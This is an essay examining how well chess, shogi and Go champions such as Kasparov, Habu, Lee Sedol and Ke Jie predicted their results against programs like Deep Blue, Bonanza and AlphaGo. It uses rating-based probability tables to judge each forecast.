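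Kasparov was still comparing Deep Blue with PC programs in the sixth game. With the score level, he played the Caro-Kann Defence as Black, allowed a well-known knight sacrifice on his seventh move, and resigned after nineteen moves. Schaeffer and Plaat supposed he had played two moves in the wrong order. But in 2024 Kasparov said he had believed the machine would never make the sacrifice, and recalled seeing a commercial program retreat the knight. Malcolm Pein, an International Master, told Doggers that Kasparov's team had been convinced Deep Blue took its openings from ChessGenius, a popular program, and had asked him to buy a copy. Pein had told them they were wrong. According to Deep Blue's developers, the sacrifice had been in its opening book for weeks.

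### Was he unlucky?

Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik recalls being sure that Kasparov would win both matches, and he still thinks Kasparov was much the stronger player in 1997. If they are right, Kasparov's forecast may have been reasonable and the result may have been bad luck.

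To estimate how much bad luck it would take, suppose that half of all games are drawn and that the games do not influence one another. The draw rate was close to this in the two Deep Blue matches, where five of the twelve games were drawn. The table gives the chances for a player with various leads in a six-game match.

| Rating lead | Win, draw and loss per game | Wins the match | Ties it | Loses it |
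|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| 35 | 30%, 50%, 20% | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| 70 | 35%, 50%, 15% | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 120 | 42%, 50%, 8% | 84% | 11% | 5% |

A player rated 35 points above an opponent loses about one match in four. Müller and Schaeffer title their chapter on 1996 and 1997 "2750", apparently as a rough rating for the best machines. Against a machine with that rating, Kasparov would have had a lead of 70 points and lost about one match in seven. With either lead, he would have been right to consider himself the favourite but wrong to regard defeat as hardly possible.

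The result does count against a forecast of 4–2, which is the 120-point row. A player with a 120-point lead loses by exactly 2½–3½ only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a player equal in strength to the opponent. The score is much weaker evidence about whether Kasparov had a small lead, because an estimate of the rating difference from six games with this many draws has a typical error of about 100 points.

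Assuming that the games were independent also overstates Kasparov's chances, because it ignores the effect of fatigue. He wrote that by the last game he had no energy left to fight, while the machine was as fresh as on the first day. Twenty-seven years later he still thought an extra rest day would have changed the sixth game, but he had accepted the schedule before the match.

Kramnik's best evidence that Kasparov had lost to Deep Blue through bad luck came from preparing for his own match against the PC program Deep Fritz, planned for 2001. He went through the 1997 Deep Blue games with Fritz running on a laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better one when it depended on positional judgement. Kramnik was shocked and could not understand how Kasparov had lost.

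Kramnik's test compared Deep Blue with a program from about four years later, so it cannot show that Deep Blue was no better than the PC programs of 1997. Soon after the match, Kasparov wrote that no other program could correctly evaluate the crucial position in game two. Agreement on most moves is also limited evidence of equal strength, because one bad move in forty can lose a game. The comparison suggests that Deep Blue was beatable, which Kasparov had never doubted, but it doesn't mean that his training games against weaker programs were good grounds for expecting to beat it.

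### The 6–4 forecast and Kasparov's later judgement

In the message admitting his optimism, Kasparov predicted that he would win a rematch 6–4. That is an expected score of 0.60, or a rating lead of about 70 points, compared with 120 for the 4–2 win he says he predicted in 1996. Lowering his estimate by this much would be a sensible response to one narrow defeat. By then he also thought that only four or five players in the world would stand a chance against the machine.

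Kasparov's forecast for a rematch was conditional on playing ten games with a rest day between each, studying ten of Deep Blue's practice games beforehand, and having an independent panel supervise the match. He also planned to prepare specifically for Deep Blue and to play normal openings, which suggests that he had identified the main mistakes in his preparation within weeks. IBM turned down the rematch and retired the machine, so the forecast was never tested.

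Kasparov has never accepted that Deep Blue was stronger. In a talk covered in Computerworld's *AI's most famous loser shares thoughts on its future*, he said he was "probably stronger objectively", citing the chess rankings. But the rankings only compared him with other humans. Deep Blue had played only twelve games, all against Kasparov, which was too few for a reliable rating. Anand wrote at the time that it was impossible to tell how strong the machine was. Kasparov led 6½–5½ over those twelve games, as ChessBase points out in *Garry Kasparov begs to differ*, but he had built that lead against the 1996 version.

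In 2024 Kasparov told Doggers that he had been the better player and would probably have won a rematch. He was much harder on his own play than in 1997, calling his preparation very poor and saying that modern engines show both sides made many mistakes. In 1997 he had thought that the second game might mark a revolution in computer science, but now he compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of an alarm clock. In excerpts from a Washington Post interview that Friedel published in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), he doesn't mention his forecasts but says that the scale of improvement in AI was "impossible to conceive".

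### Kramnik, Adams and the later programs

Kramnik recalls in the foreword that working with Fritz on his laptop left him "even a bit frightened", because he was about to play the same program on a faster computer. Like Kasparov, he judged one machine by another, but more carefully. He compared the moves both programs chose in the same positions and revised his opinion when the result surprised him.

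Kramnik described his fright sixteen years after the match, which eventually took place in Bahrain in 2002, and he does not say what score he had expected. His fright is evidence that he took Deep Fritz seriously, but not that he expected to lose. He led 3–1 after four games, then blundered a piece in the fifth and lost the sixth after an ambitious sacrifice. The match ended 4–4.

Kasparov had also become more cautious. In ChessBase's *Questions, questions* (2002), he said that the issue in future matches would be whether a human could win even one game. He repeated this in January 2003, shortly before he drew 3–3 with Deep Junior, an Israeli program that he considered clearly better than Deep Blue. He gave no date, but his forecast was much more accurate than "never" had been. Kramnik estimates that humans no longer had any chance by around 2010.

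The drawn matches also give some support to the view that Kasparov was stronger than Deep Blue in 1997. If Deep Blue was weaker than Deep Fritz and Deep Junior, and the two champions could draw with those programs, then a champion was probably a little stronger than Deep Blue. The inference is loose, because by 2002 both men knew far more about playing computers and could study their opponents' earlier versions and published games.

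Kramnik had a clearer warning before he played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in 2006. In June 2005 the English grandmaster Michael Adams, then among the world's top ten, had lost 5½–½ to Hydra, a program running on special-purpose hardware. Hydra was a different machine, and judging Deep Fritz by it would have risked the reverse of Kasparov's mistake, overestimating the machine. But Adams's loss made it much harder to defend a confident forecast of a human win.

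Kramnik lost the 2006 match in Bonn 4–2, drawing four games and losing two, one after he overlooked a mate in one. In his foreword he wrote that beating a top program was by then "already difficult, but still not totally impossible", but he didn't say what result he had expected or whether he had expected to do worse than in 2002. His view of computers had clearly changed since 1997, when he was sure that Kasparov would win, but mostly before his first match with Deep Fritz.

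## Shogi professionals' forecasts of the year they would lose

In 1996, the year Kasparov gave himself "a few years", the Japanese shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu was asked when a computer would beat him and answered "2015", according to Takizawa's *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004*.

Shogi is a relative of chess in which each player has twenty pieces and tries to checkmate the other's king on a nine-by-nine board. A player who captures a piece can use a later turn to put it back on almost any empty square as their own, so an average position has about 80 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess.

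That difference compounds as a program looks further ahead. Shogi has about 27 times as many four-move sequences as chess, and about 3,900 times as many ten-move sequences. Programs skip most of these sequences, so the real handicap is smaller, but it was large enough to make early forecasts pessimistic. When Takizawa's group wrote the first shogi program in 1974, programs were predicted to need about fifty years to reach amateur 1-dan, the level of a good club player. By 1995, 21 years later, Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player and computer scientist, thought the best programs were already a strong 1-dan.

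### The 1996 survey

Habu apparently gave his answer in a survey of professionals for that year's *Shogi Yearbook*. The exact question, the number of respondents and the other answers have not been found, so it is unclear how much his answer differed from his colleagues'. Takizawa calls Habu one of the few professionals who recognised how much the programs had improved, which suggests that his view was unusual.

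Better evidence of the spread of opinion comes from three years later, when the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Stacked to Master Japanese Chess* (1999) reported predictions of when a computer might be good enough to beat Habu. They ran from ten years away to never. The newspaper doesn't name the people who made them, and some may have been programmers. Habu joked that in a two-day game he would want the computer's power shut off while he rested.

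All these are dated predictions, and unlike Levy, Habu had no money on his.

### Watanabe and Bonanza

In October 2005 the Japan Shogi Association barred its professionals from playing programs in public without permission. Its president, Kunio Yonenaga, later explained that a professional's win against a computer was not news but a loss was a big deal. He wanted sponsors to pay at least 100 million yen a game. The date of the first professional defeat would therefore depend on when the association allowed games, as well as on how strong the programs were.

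The association did allow a game on 21 March 2007 between Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryuo title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi, and a program called Bonanza. Its author, Kunihito Hoki, was a chemist who had come across the literature on computer chess in 2004. He made the program examine every legal move and adapted methods from his work on controlling chemical reactions to let it learn how to score positions, as his slides, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, describe. Bonanza won the world computer championship in 2006.

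Watanabe rated Bonanza at between 1-dan and 3-dan, far below himself. Like Kasparov, he prepared by studying games from an earlier version, but the one he met was stronger and ran on a faster computer. He won, as he had expected, but said afterwards that he could have lost if Bonanza had defended before it attacked. He reportedly wrote on his blog that he had thought programs "still had quite a way to go" and now had to recognise that they were becoming a match for professionals.

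Habu gave a more precise estimate in a newspaper column five days after the game, rating Bonanza 2-dan in the apprentice league, two grades below the lowest professional rank.

Watanabe did not revise his opinion by much. In June 2008 he reportedly told the *Yomiuri Shimbun* that he expected to be able to beat shogi software for the next ten years. A month earlier, programs had beaten two of the country's leading amateurs in fifteen-minute games. Those were fast games against weaker players, so they didn't show that Watanabe was in danger, but ten years was a long time to forecast. In September, in *コンピュータ囲碁研究の現状と展望*, a talk mainly about Go, Nakamura (2008) said that the day of shogi's defeat was close at hand. Because "close at hand" doesn't specify a date, his forecast was harder to prove wrong than Watanabe's, but also less useful.

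No official game tested Watanabe's claim, but a program beat the holder of the other leading title, the Meijin, in 2017, a year before the ten years were up. On Floodgate, a server where programs play each other for ratings, the highest rating had risen from 3,054 in May 2011 to 3,998 by then. Gains against other programs may exaggerate gains against people, but after a rise of more than 900 points, Watanabe was unlikely to still be ahead.

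### The professionals who lost

In April 2010 the Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's main association of computer scientists, formally challenged the shogi association. That October Ichiyo Shimizu, a women's champion, lost to Akara 2010, a system in which four programs voted on each move. Her loss was weak evidence of how the best players would do, because women professionals had a separate league and Watanabe thought she had missed plenty of chances to win.

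Yonenaga, who had limited these games, played the next one himself. He was 68 and retired, and had last won the Meijin title in 1993. He lost a quick online game to a program called Bonkras in December 2011, then lost the formal game, with three hours a side, on 14 January 2012. In both games he answered the program's first move with an odd king move to take it out of its stored openings. This anti-computer play suggests that he didn't expect to win by playing normally, though no forecast of his has turned up. Asiajin, a website on Japanese technology, called the defeat the first time a computer had beaten a top professional, though "former top professional" would be fairer.

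Active professionals first took part in the Denou-sen, a series of matches between humans and programs, in 2013. Five of them each played one game against a different program, winning one, drawing one and losing three. Shin'ichi Sato, who lost on 30 March, was the first active professional to lose such a game. Hiroyuki Miura, who was ranked fifteenth and was the strongest of the five, lost to GPS Shogi, which ran on 667 computers. Before the game he had promised to play with all his heart and soul, without predicting the result. Afterwards he said that if he had known how strong the program was, he would have prepared earlier and with a greater sense of danger.

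The organisers gave the players much better conditions in 2014. Each program had to run on a single processor, its author couldn't change it after the qualifying tournament in November, and the professionals could practise against it until the match in March and April. Kasparov had blamed his defeat partly on having no games to study. The five professionals had months to study the programs they would face, but they still lost 4–1. Habu, who was watching, called the machines "extraordinarily strong". Another team of professionals won 3–2 in 2015, so good preparation could still make a difference.

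In April and May 2017 Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin, lost both his games to Ponanza. He had five hours a game, which Kimura, another professional, thought was enough for a player to show his full strength. According to Kimura's lecture *講演「人工知能について思うこと」*, the organisers chose five hours because three was rather short and six would tire a human. No prediction by Sato has turned up either. Ponanza had beaten another strong professional, Takayuki Yamasaki, the year before, so Sato can hardly have expected an easy opponent.

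### Which defeat counts

Whether Habu was right depends on what he meant by "a computer beats the professionals". The table scores his answer, and the two ends of the range from 1999, against six events that phrase could describe.

| Event | Date | "2015" | "Ten years hence" (about 2009) | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats a women's champion | October 2010 | 5 years late | 1 year early | Wrong |
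| A program beats a former Meijin | January 2012 | 3 years late | 3 years early | Wrong |
| A program beats an active professional | March 2013 | 2 years late | 4 years early | Wrong |
| Programs catch up with the top players | February 2015, by one estimate | Right | 6 years early | Wrong |
| A program beats the reigning Meijin | Spring 2017 | 2 years early | 8 years early | Wrong |
| A program beats Habu in an official match | Has not happened | Wrong | Wrong | Not refuted |

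Habu's forecast is best read as the year a program would be strong enough to beat him. Takizawa's wording is that a computer would beat *him*, which taken literally points to the last row. But Habu has never played a leading program in an official match, so "never" would be the right answer only because nobody arranged one. Yamashita (2014), in *Pro Shogi Player's Rating and Game Records Analysis*, found that two kinds of rating both made Habu the strongest player of the previous twenty years. Catching up with the top players therefore meant catching up with Habu, so the fourth row is the right one for him. If the yearbook asked its professionals about the defeat of *any* professional, the third row would be fairer, and his forecast was two years off.

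The date in the fourth row comes from the Information Processing Society, which closed the project behind Akara 2010 in 2015, judging that the goal had in effect been reached. Matsubara (2015), the project's chairman, wrote in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* that an analysis showed programs level with the top professionals as of February that year, by which he meant that a program would probably win more games than it lost over a long series. He regretted that no top professional, meaning someone who had held several major titles over several years, had played a program since the project began.

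So Habu's forecast is exactly right only by an estimate, and that estimate is less certain than it looks. The analysis that Matsubara cites came out in August 2014, so its February 2015 date was presumably a projection. Others would date the crossover differently. Kosaku's study of how programs changed professional openings, *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, describes several programs as approaching the top human level by April 2011. Around then, the developer of Bonkras placed the best programs only among the lower and middle ranks of professionals, and in 2012 Watanabe put them at 4-dan, the lowest professional rank. Those two opinions fit a crossover in the middle of the decade better than one in 2011.

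Floodgate's top rating rose by an average of 169 points a year between 2011 and 2018. At that rate, the 400-point shift from a clear human advantage to a clear machine advantage would take roughly two and a half years, so a forecast that was off by a few years could miss the whole crossover.

If programs had drawn level with Habu in 2015 after gaining 169 points in each of the years before, and he had played one serious game a year, his chance of losing would have been about 5 per cent in 2012, 13 per cent in 2013, 27 per cent in 2014 and 50 per cent in 2015. These figures treat the expected score as the chance of winning, because draws are very rare in shogi. Including the small risks of 2010 and 2011, he would have had a 41 per cent chance of losing at least once by the end of 2014, and 71 per cent by the end of 2015. The most likely year for his first defeat would also have been 2015.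 With several games a year, it would have been earlier.

### Skill or luck

At least one forecaster was likely to come close to the right year by chance. A forecaster who picks a year at random from 2000 to 2049 has a 10 per cent chance of landing within two years of 2015. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent among ten such forecasters and 96 per cent among thirty. Picking out the most accurate of thirty old forecasts therefore gives no evidence that the person who made it could predict well.

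Habu's case is a little better than this, because he was the strongest player in the country, and someone in 1996 who wanted a single professional's opinion would probably have asked him. If we treat him as chosen in advance, his success carries some weight. Suppose a skilled forecaster would come within two years 30 per cent of the time and a guesser 10 per cent. An observer who began with even odds that Habu was skilled should then move to 75 per cent. But this is generous, because if he had said 2040, his answer would be much less famous and we might be discussing somebody else's. And if people would also have given him credit for coming within two years of 2013 or 2017, any year from 2011 to 2019 would have counted, and a guesser would land in that range 18 per cent of the time.

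His reasons would settle more than any of this arithmetic, and he doesn't seem to have left any. Takizawa reports only the year.

Forecasters had two good ways to estimate the date, but there is no sign that Habu used either. The first was to compare shogi with chess. In 1978 the best chess program was a couple of hundred points behind Levy, an International Master, and eighteen years later, in February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against the world champion. Shogi programs were at good club level in the mid-1990s, so the same timetable would have given a date of about 2014, or somewhat later because they were starting from further back. The second was to estimate when programs would search deeply enough. In 1999 the programmer Kazuro Morita told the Los Angeles Times that a good shogi program would need to read at least twenty moves ahead, and GPS Shogi was averaging about 22 when it beat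 Miura in 2013. A forecaster with Morita's threshold and a guess about the growth of computing power could have come quite close.

Habu also could not have foreseen how the progress would come. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* (Takizawa, 2019) reports that programs improved rapidly from about 2005. Hoki, whose learning method appeared that year, had not yet read a paper on computer chess when Habu made his forecast. Without a jump of that kind, his forecast of 2015 might have been too early. A forecast can allow for unknown improvements, though Levy's in 1973 did not.

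The strongest evidence in Habu's favour is that he went on judging programs well. In 1999 he was already joking about the conditions for a match. In 2007 he placed Bonanza just below professional level, and six years later active professionals were losing to programs. He had far more to go on by then, so these later opinions don't independently prove that his 1996 forecast was well founded, but they suggest that he watched what the programs were doing and adjusted his views. I'd guess it is somewhat more likely than not that his answer of 2015 was an informed estimate, though the exact year owed a good deal to luck.

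## Go professionals before AlphaGo

Go professionals had much less warning than shogi professionals, who played programs in public for ten years and could see earlier players' defeats. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 five months later, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0.

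In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs before AlphaGo played at amateur level and beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. According to Youkyung Lee, the Go community thought computers would need a few generations to match human players.

### Fan Hui

Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale from 1 to 9. He later said he had expected to win because his opponent was only a program. That was a reasonable expectation, since no program had yet beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, so he had no chance to make a public prediction beforehand.

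Fan lost all five formal games. He also played five faster, informal games and won two. Afterwards he compared the program to a wall. He had less information than any of the later champions because he could not study games by an earlier version.

### Lee's statements in February and March

Lee had Fan's games to study when he predicted on 22 February 2016 that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In a press release that day (Google DeepMind, 2016), he said he had heard that the program was strong and getting stronger, but was "confident that I can win, at least this time". In interviews that week, he said he had taken five minutes to accept the challenge and that DeepMind might claim a moral victory even if he won 4–1.

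Lee also knew that he would not be playing the October version. He told an interviewer that DeepMind must have updated the program many times in four or five months, but that this was not long enough for it to challenge him. He underestimated how quickly the program would improve, though he did think that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess.

The translator's correction to the Associated Press story changed Lee's reported view of the program's skill from "a few levels lower" than his own to "slightly lower", which fits his forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 much less well. A lead of 50 rating points seems a fair reading of "slightly", and a player with that lead wins at least four games out of five only about 29 per cent of the time. Perhaps Lee was being polite about the program, or perhaps he hadn't connected his opinion of its play with the score he predicted.

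On 8 March, the day before the first game, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained to the press in Seoul how AlphaGo worked. Lee had learned that the program narrowed its search to promising moves, much as a professional does, rather than trying to examine everything. He had assumed that a machine would lack intuition, but now said that the algorithm might have acquired some, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. For the first time he admitted that he could lose, though he said human error would be the likely cause.

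His forecast changed less than his tone. Hojoon Lee, a reporter for the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, quoted him as thinking he would probably not win all five games. He conceded very little by this, because even a player rated 330 points above an opponent, with about an 87% chance of winning each game, has only about an even chance of winning all five. He still expected to win the match, and he told reporters that he had never thought about losing the first game, according to The Korea Times.

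### The October program and the March program

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), a paper on the later program AlphaGo Zero, gives Elo ratings of 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Lee's own rating was between about 3,520 and 3,590. The higher figure is his rating for 20 April 2016 on Go Ratings, a website that rates professionals by their results, and the lower one is a rough estimate for March.

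Lee's rating of 3,520 was 376 points higher than the October version's, which gives him a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−376/400)), or about 0.90, of winning each game. His chance of winning all five games was 0.90⁵ = 0.59, and his chance of losing exactly one, which can happen in five ways, was 5 × 0.90⁴ × 0.10 = 0.33. Using unrounded figures, his chance of winning at least four games was 91 per cent. Against the March version he was 219 points behind, which gives him a 0.22 chance of winning each game and a 1 per cent chance of winning at least four.

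| Lee's rating | Version of AlphaGo | Lee's chance per game | Wins at least four of five | Wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,520 | October 2015 (3,144) | 0.90 | 91% | 99% |
| 3,520 | March 2016 (3,739) | 0.22 | 1% | 8% |
| 3,590 | October 2015 (3,144) | 0.93 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 3,590 | March 2016 (3,739) | 0.30 | 3% | 16% |

Lee's forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 would have been very good against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan. The 595 Elo points that AlphaGo gained between the two matches could account for nearly all of his error. Kasparov had also studied an earlier version of his opponent, but he knew so little about Deep Blue's strength that several of his assumptions may have been wrong at once.

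DeepMind had changed the program in those months. The October version used one neural network to suggest moves and another, the value network, to predict the winner from a position. DeepMind had trained the value network on games that the move-suggesting network played against itself without looking ahead. For the March version, it used fast games played by the complete program, which were of much higher quality, and repeated the process several times. It also made both networks larger, trained them for longer and ran them on Google's specialised chips, which let the program evaluate positions faster.

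A gain of 595 points in five months is about 119 a month, whereas the top shogi programs had gained about 169 a year. If AlphaGo improved at a constant rate, it reached Lee's level around mid-January 2016. The crossover, about 400 points wide, would have lasted from late November to early March. No professional played the program in public during that time, so Lee had no way to learn that it was catching up.

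### How far to trust the ratings

The estimate of 0.22 for Lee's chance of winning a game is partly circular. Programs that play mostly against each other get unrealistically high ratings, so Silver and colleagues included the results of the Fan and Lee matches to tie their scale to human players. A 4–1 score on its own corresponds to a lead of about 241 points, which would put AlphaGo at about 3,760 if Lee was at 3,520, close to its published rating of 3,739. Calculating Lee's chances from that rating therefore largely reuses the match result, which is why 0.22 is close to the one game in five that he won.

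Only ten games connected the two scales, and an estimate based on one win in five has a typical error of nearly 200 points. The other games behind the ratings were between programs playing at five seconds a move, whereas Lee and AlphaGo had two hours each. Go Ratings recalculates old ratings as new results come in, so its figure for April 2016 may differ from the one shown that month.

Go Ratings treated the same match differently and gave AlphaGo a much smaller lead. It ranked AlphaGo fourth in the world, one place above Lee, DW reported at the end of the match. By July AlphaGo ranked first (Ma, 2016, *AlphaGo now world's No. 1 Go player*), although it had played no public games since March. If AlphaGo was only Lee's equal, Lee had a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four games.

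These problems make the size of the improvement uncertain, but there was still an improvement. A forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 had roughly a 90% chance of being right against the October version, and at best about a 20% chance against the March version. The October rating is also less circular, since it comes from the original paper and doesn't depend on the match with Lee. But Lee could not have looked up the March rating, because DeepMind published it in October 2017, nineteen months after the match.

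### What Lee could have inferred in January

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published in *Nature* before Lee's match, announced the win over Fan and described how the program worked. Lee or an adviser could have used it to estimate how strong the program had been in October and how much stronger it might be by March.

The 5–0 score in October was limited evidence of AlphaGo's strength at the time. Fan was rated about 2,900. A program rated 3,144 would beat him in all five games about 32 per cent of the time, and one as strong as Lee would do so about 86 per cent of the time. Based on the formal games alone, AlphaGo might already have been Lee's equal. In DeepMind's press release, Kang Dongyun, a 9-dan professional, noted that some people had said before the match that Fan had been too weak to reveal the program's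 true level.

But Fan's two wins in the informal games make it very unlikely that the program was that strong in October. A program rated 3,144 would win exactly three of five games against him about 21 per cent of the time, and one as strong as Lee would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Fan's wins are more impressive because fast games usually favour the machine. AlphaGo had also won 494 of 495 games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 points. A chart by DeepMind (2017) rates Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of those programs, at about 1,900, so this record suggests that AlphaGo's rating was around 3,000 at most. Lee was right that the October program was weaker than he was.

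It was harder to judge how much AlphaGo had improved since October. In the same press release, Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the South Korean team, said that Lee would easily beat the program if it was still at its October level, but that nobody outside DeepMind knew how far it had come. The Korean version of his statement adds that the result was therefore hard to predict. Yoo had no private information, but he allowed for the possibility that AlphaGo had improved.

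The table shows how Lee's chances depended on that gain, assuming that he had a rating of 3,520.

| AlphaGo's gain since October | Lee wins the match | Lee wins at least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 91% |
| 200 points | 88% | 60% |
| 400 points | 44% | 15% |
| 600 points | 7% | 1% |

A forecaster who thought all four gains equally likely would have given Lee a 59 per cent chance of winning the match and a 42 per cent chance of winning at least four games. One who thought large gains less likely, with weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, would have put those chances at 75 and 58 per cent. Lee could reasonably call himself the favourite, but the evidence didn't support near-certainty and only weakly supported predicting a lopsided score.

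Lee's forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 implies a lead of 136 to 240 points. He expected the match to be even in a year or two, so the program would have to gain about 70 to 240 points a year. Shogi programs had improved at about that pace, so it was a sensible guess for someone who knew how programs had done in other games. Over the five months, AlphaGo actually improved at a rate equivalent to about 1,400 points a year.

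The *Nature* paper contained one good reason to expect more. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, so it didn't need human experts to find and correct its weaknesses, as Deep Blue's team had done. A stronger program could also generate better games for the next round of training. A specialist might have seen in January that DeepMind would try this. It was much harder to predict whether it would bring 100 points or 600, and Lee said in March that he did not fully understand how the program worked.

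DeepMind's challenge was also a clue to AlphaGo's strength, and recognizing it took no technical knowledge. Lee Changho, the only player with more international titles than Lee Sedol, reasoned that DeepMind had issued the challenge because it thought AlphaGo had a chance. The company had seen the program's latest games and chosen one of the best players in the world as the opponent, with a million dollars at stake. The press release even included a question prepared for journalists that mentioned DeepMind's estimate of its chances as 50:50. Lee Changho still expected Lee Sedol to win. The challenge was only modest evidence of strength, because a company may accept a likely defeat for publicity, but it should have made zero improvement seem less likely.

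### Moves that looked like mistakes

Professionals also had difficulty judging AlphaGo by its moves, because its value network estimated the chance of winning, not the margin. A human player who is ahead usually tries to stay well ahead, since a large lead protects against later errors. AlphaGo would choose a move with a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points, which an observer counting points would call a mistake.

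This could have made the October games look weaker than they were. Kang reviewed the game records and praised the program's play, but he found huge mistakes in standard sequences and some unnecessary moves. He expected AlphaGo to win some games but lose the match. The unnecessary moves may well have been harmless if the program made them when it was already winning.

Indifference to the margin of victory explains the other mistakes less well. Standard sequences mostly occur in the corners early in the game, when neither side has a safe lead, so a bad move there normally reduces the chance of winning as well as the score. Some of these apparent mistakes may have been good moves that professionals did not yet appreciate, but others were probably errors by a program that was still a few hundred rating points weaker than Lee.

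The winning margins could hardly have misled anyone. Fan resigned four of the five formal games and lost the other by two and a half points. More importantly, AlphaGo's rating of 3,144 was based on wins and losses, so narrow wins did not lower it, and it still put the October version well below Lee.

If anything, Lee seems to have overrated the October version of AlphaGo. According to the corrected translation, he thought it slightly weaker than himself, while the ratings put it about 376 points behind him. The correction matters because the original wording would have made him look like a professional who had mistaken an unusual style for a weak one. The program's style may have led other observers to underrate it, but there is little sign that the style caused Lee's error.

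AlphaGo's play misled people during the match against Lee Sedol. Late in the second game, it made a move that commentators thought was a blatant mistake and that seemed to give Lee a chance. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game, suggested that a slack move by AlphaGo might be better understood as a declaration of victory. Hassabis said that the program's estimate had favoured it since the middle of the game, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead.

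### The match and Lee's later accounts

AlphaGo won the first three games. In the first, Lee played an odd seventh stone, which one reviewer took as a test of the program's opening. Yoo thought that Lee had tried to unsettle AlphaGo with difficult moves in the first game and had played safe in the second. Michael Redmond, an American professional, suspected that Lee had departed from his own style in both games to look for a weakness, according to Google's account of the match. This was a form of anti-computer play that Lee had to improvise against a version whose games he had never seen. He returned to his normal style in the third game and lost again.

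Lee won the fourth game with a brilliant 78th move, which AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Hassabis had explained that the program would not learn during the match, because a handful of games was far too little data, whereas Lee could learn from every game. Song Taegon, a Korean commentator, thought Lee could now read the program better and expected the fifth game to be closer. It was close, but Lee lost.

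Lee's clearest admission came after the third game, when he said he had misjudged AlphaGo's capabilities. He thought he would have lost the first game even if he had replayed it, because he had not known at the time what he was facing. This fits well with the explanation that he based his forecast on an earlier version of AlphaGo, though a player who has just lost three games in a row is unlikely to give a detached account of his own forecast.

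After winning the fourth game, Lee recalled predicting that he would win every game or lose only one. He said that if he had won the first three games and then lost this one, it would have damaged his reputation. He seems to have remembered the three-week-old forecast accurately, and he was frank about his earlier confidence.

His later interviews are mostly about what the defeat meant to him. When he retired in November 2019, he said that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In July 2024 he told *The New York Times* that losing to AI had in a sense meant the collapse of his world, and that he could no longer enjoy the game. His shock suggests that his confidence in February 2016 was sincere, but we can learn little from it about why he was confident. His 2024 remarks also came after eight years in which programs had moved far beyond any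 human player.

Lee was too pessimistic in a later forecast. In December 2019 he played three games against HanDol, a Korean program. Before the first, he said that he expected to lose even with a two-stone head start, but he won. He then lost the second game, which he played without a handicap, and the third, in which he again had two stones. One game is weak evidence that he misjudged the program, but he was less confident than when he had thought that five months was too little time for a program to become his equal.

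### Ke Jie

Ke Jie was eighteen when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and he had led the world rankings since 2014. Before the match, DeepMind quoted him as saying he had once thought that AI could never beat humans, or at least not within ten years. He called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui unbelievable, expected Lee to win in March, and wanted to play AlphaGo himself.

On the day that Lee lost the first game, Ke wrote online that AlphaGo might be able to beat Lee but could not beat him. Ke had beaten Lee in an international team event only days earlier, so he had some reason to think he was the better player, but AlphaGo could still be stronger than both of them. The World Economic Forum (2017) gives Ke's rating in October 2017 as about 3,700. If he was already that strong in March 2016, which is probably generous, he had about a 44 per cent chance of winning a single game against the version that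 beat Lee, and a 40 per cent chance of winning a best-of-five match. He could reasonably have said that he had a good chance, but his claim that the program could not beat him went far beyond the evidence.

Ke changed his mind more than once in the following week. After studying the first three games, he said he would quite probably lose under the same conditions, but he became more confident again after Lee won the fourth. Both changes were in the right direction, but a single game should have changed his confidence only slightly. AlphaGo had won three out of four games against a top player, and even a clear favourite can be expected to lose sometimes.

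By the time Ke got his match, DeepMind had built a much stronger version, AlphaGo Master. Around the turn of the year, it had won all sixty of its fast online games against leading professionals, including Ke. If the professionals had a 5 per cent chance of winning each game, they would have lost all sixty only about 5 per cent of the time. The results therefore suggest that Master was at least 500 rating points ahead in fast games, and a player that far behind has less than a 1 per cent chance of winning a best-of-three match. Humans play better with more time, but nobody had evidence that extra time would make up for such a large gap.

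On the eve of the match, in May 2017, Ke no longer claimed that he would win. He wrote that AI had improved faster than anyone had imagined and that the future belonged to it. He promised to play with all his passion and not to retreat, and said that these would be his last three games against a machine. Much like Miura before his 2013 shogi game, he spoke about effort and did not predict the result. These statements fitted the evidence better than anything else he said about AlphaGo.

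Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. Against a human, the half-point margin would suggest a very close contest, but it isn't evidence of one here because AlphaGo Master chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Master's rating was 4,858, which would give a player rated 3,700 about one chance in 800 of winning a game. The true gap in strength may have been smaller, because Master's rating came from games against other programs and Ke's from games against people.

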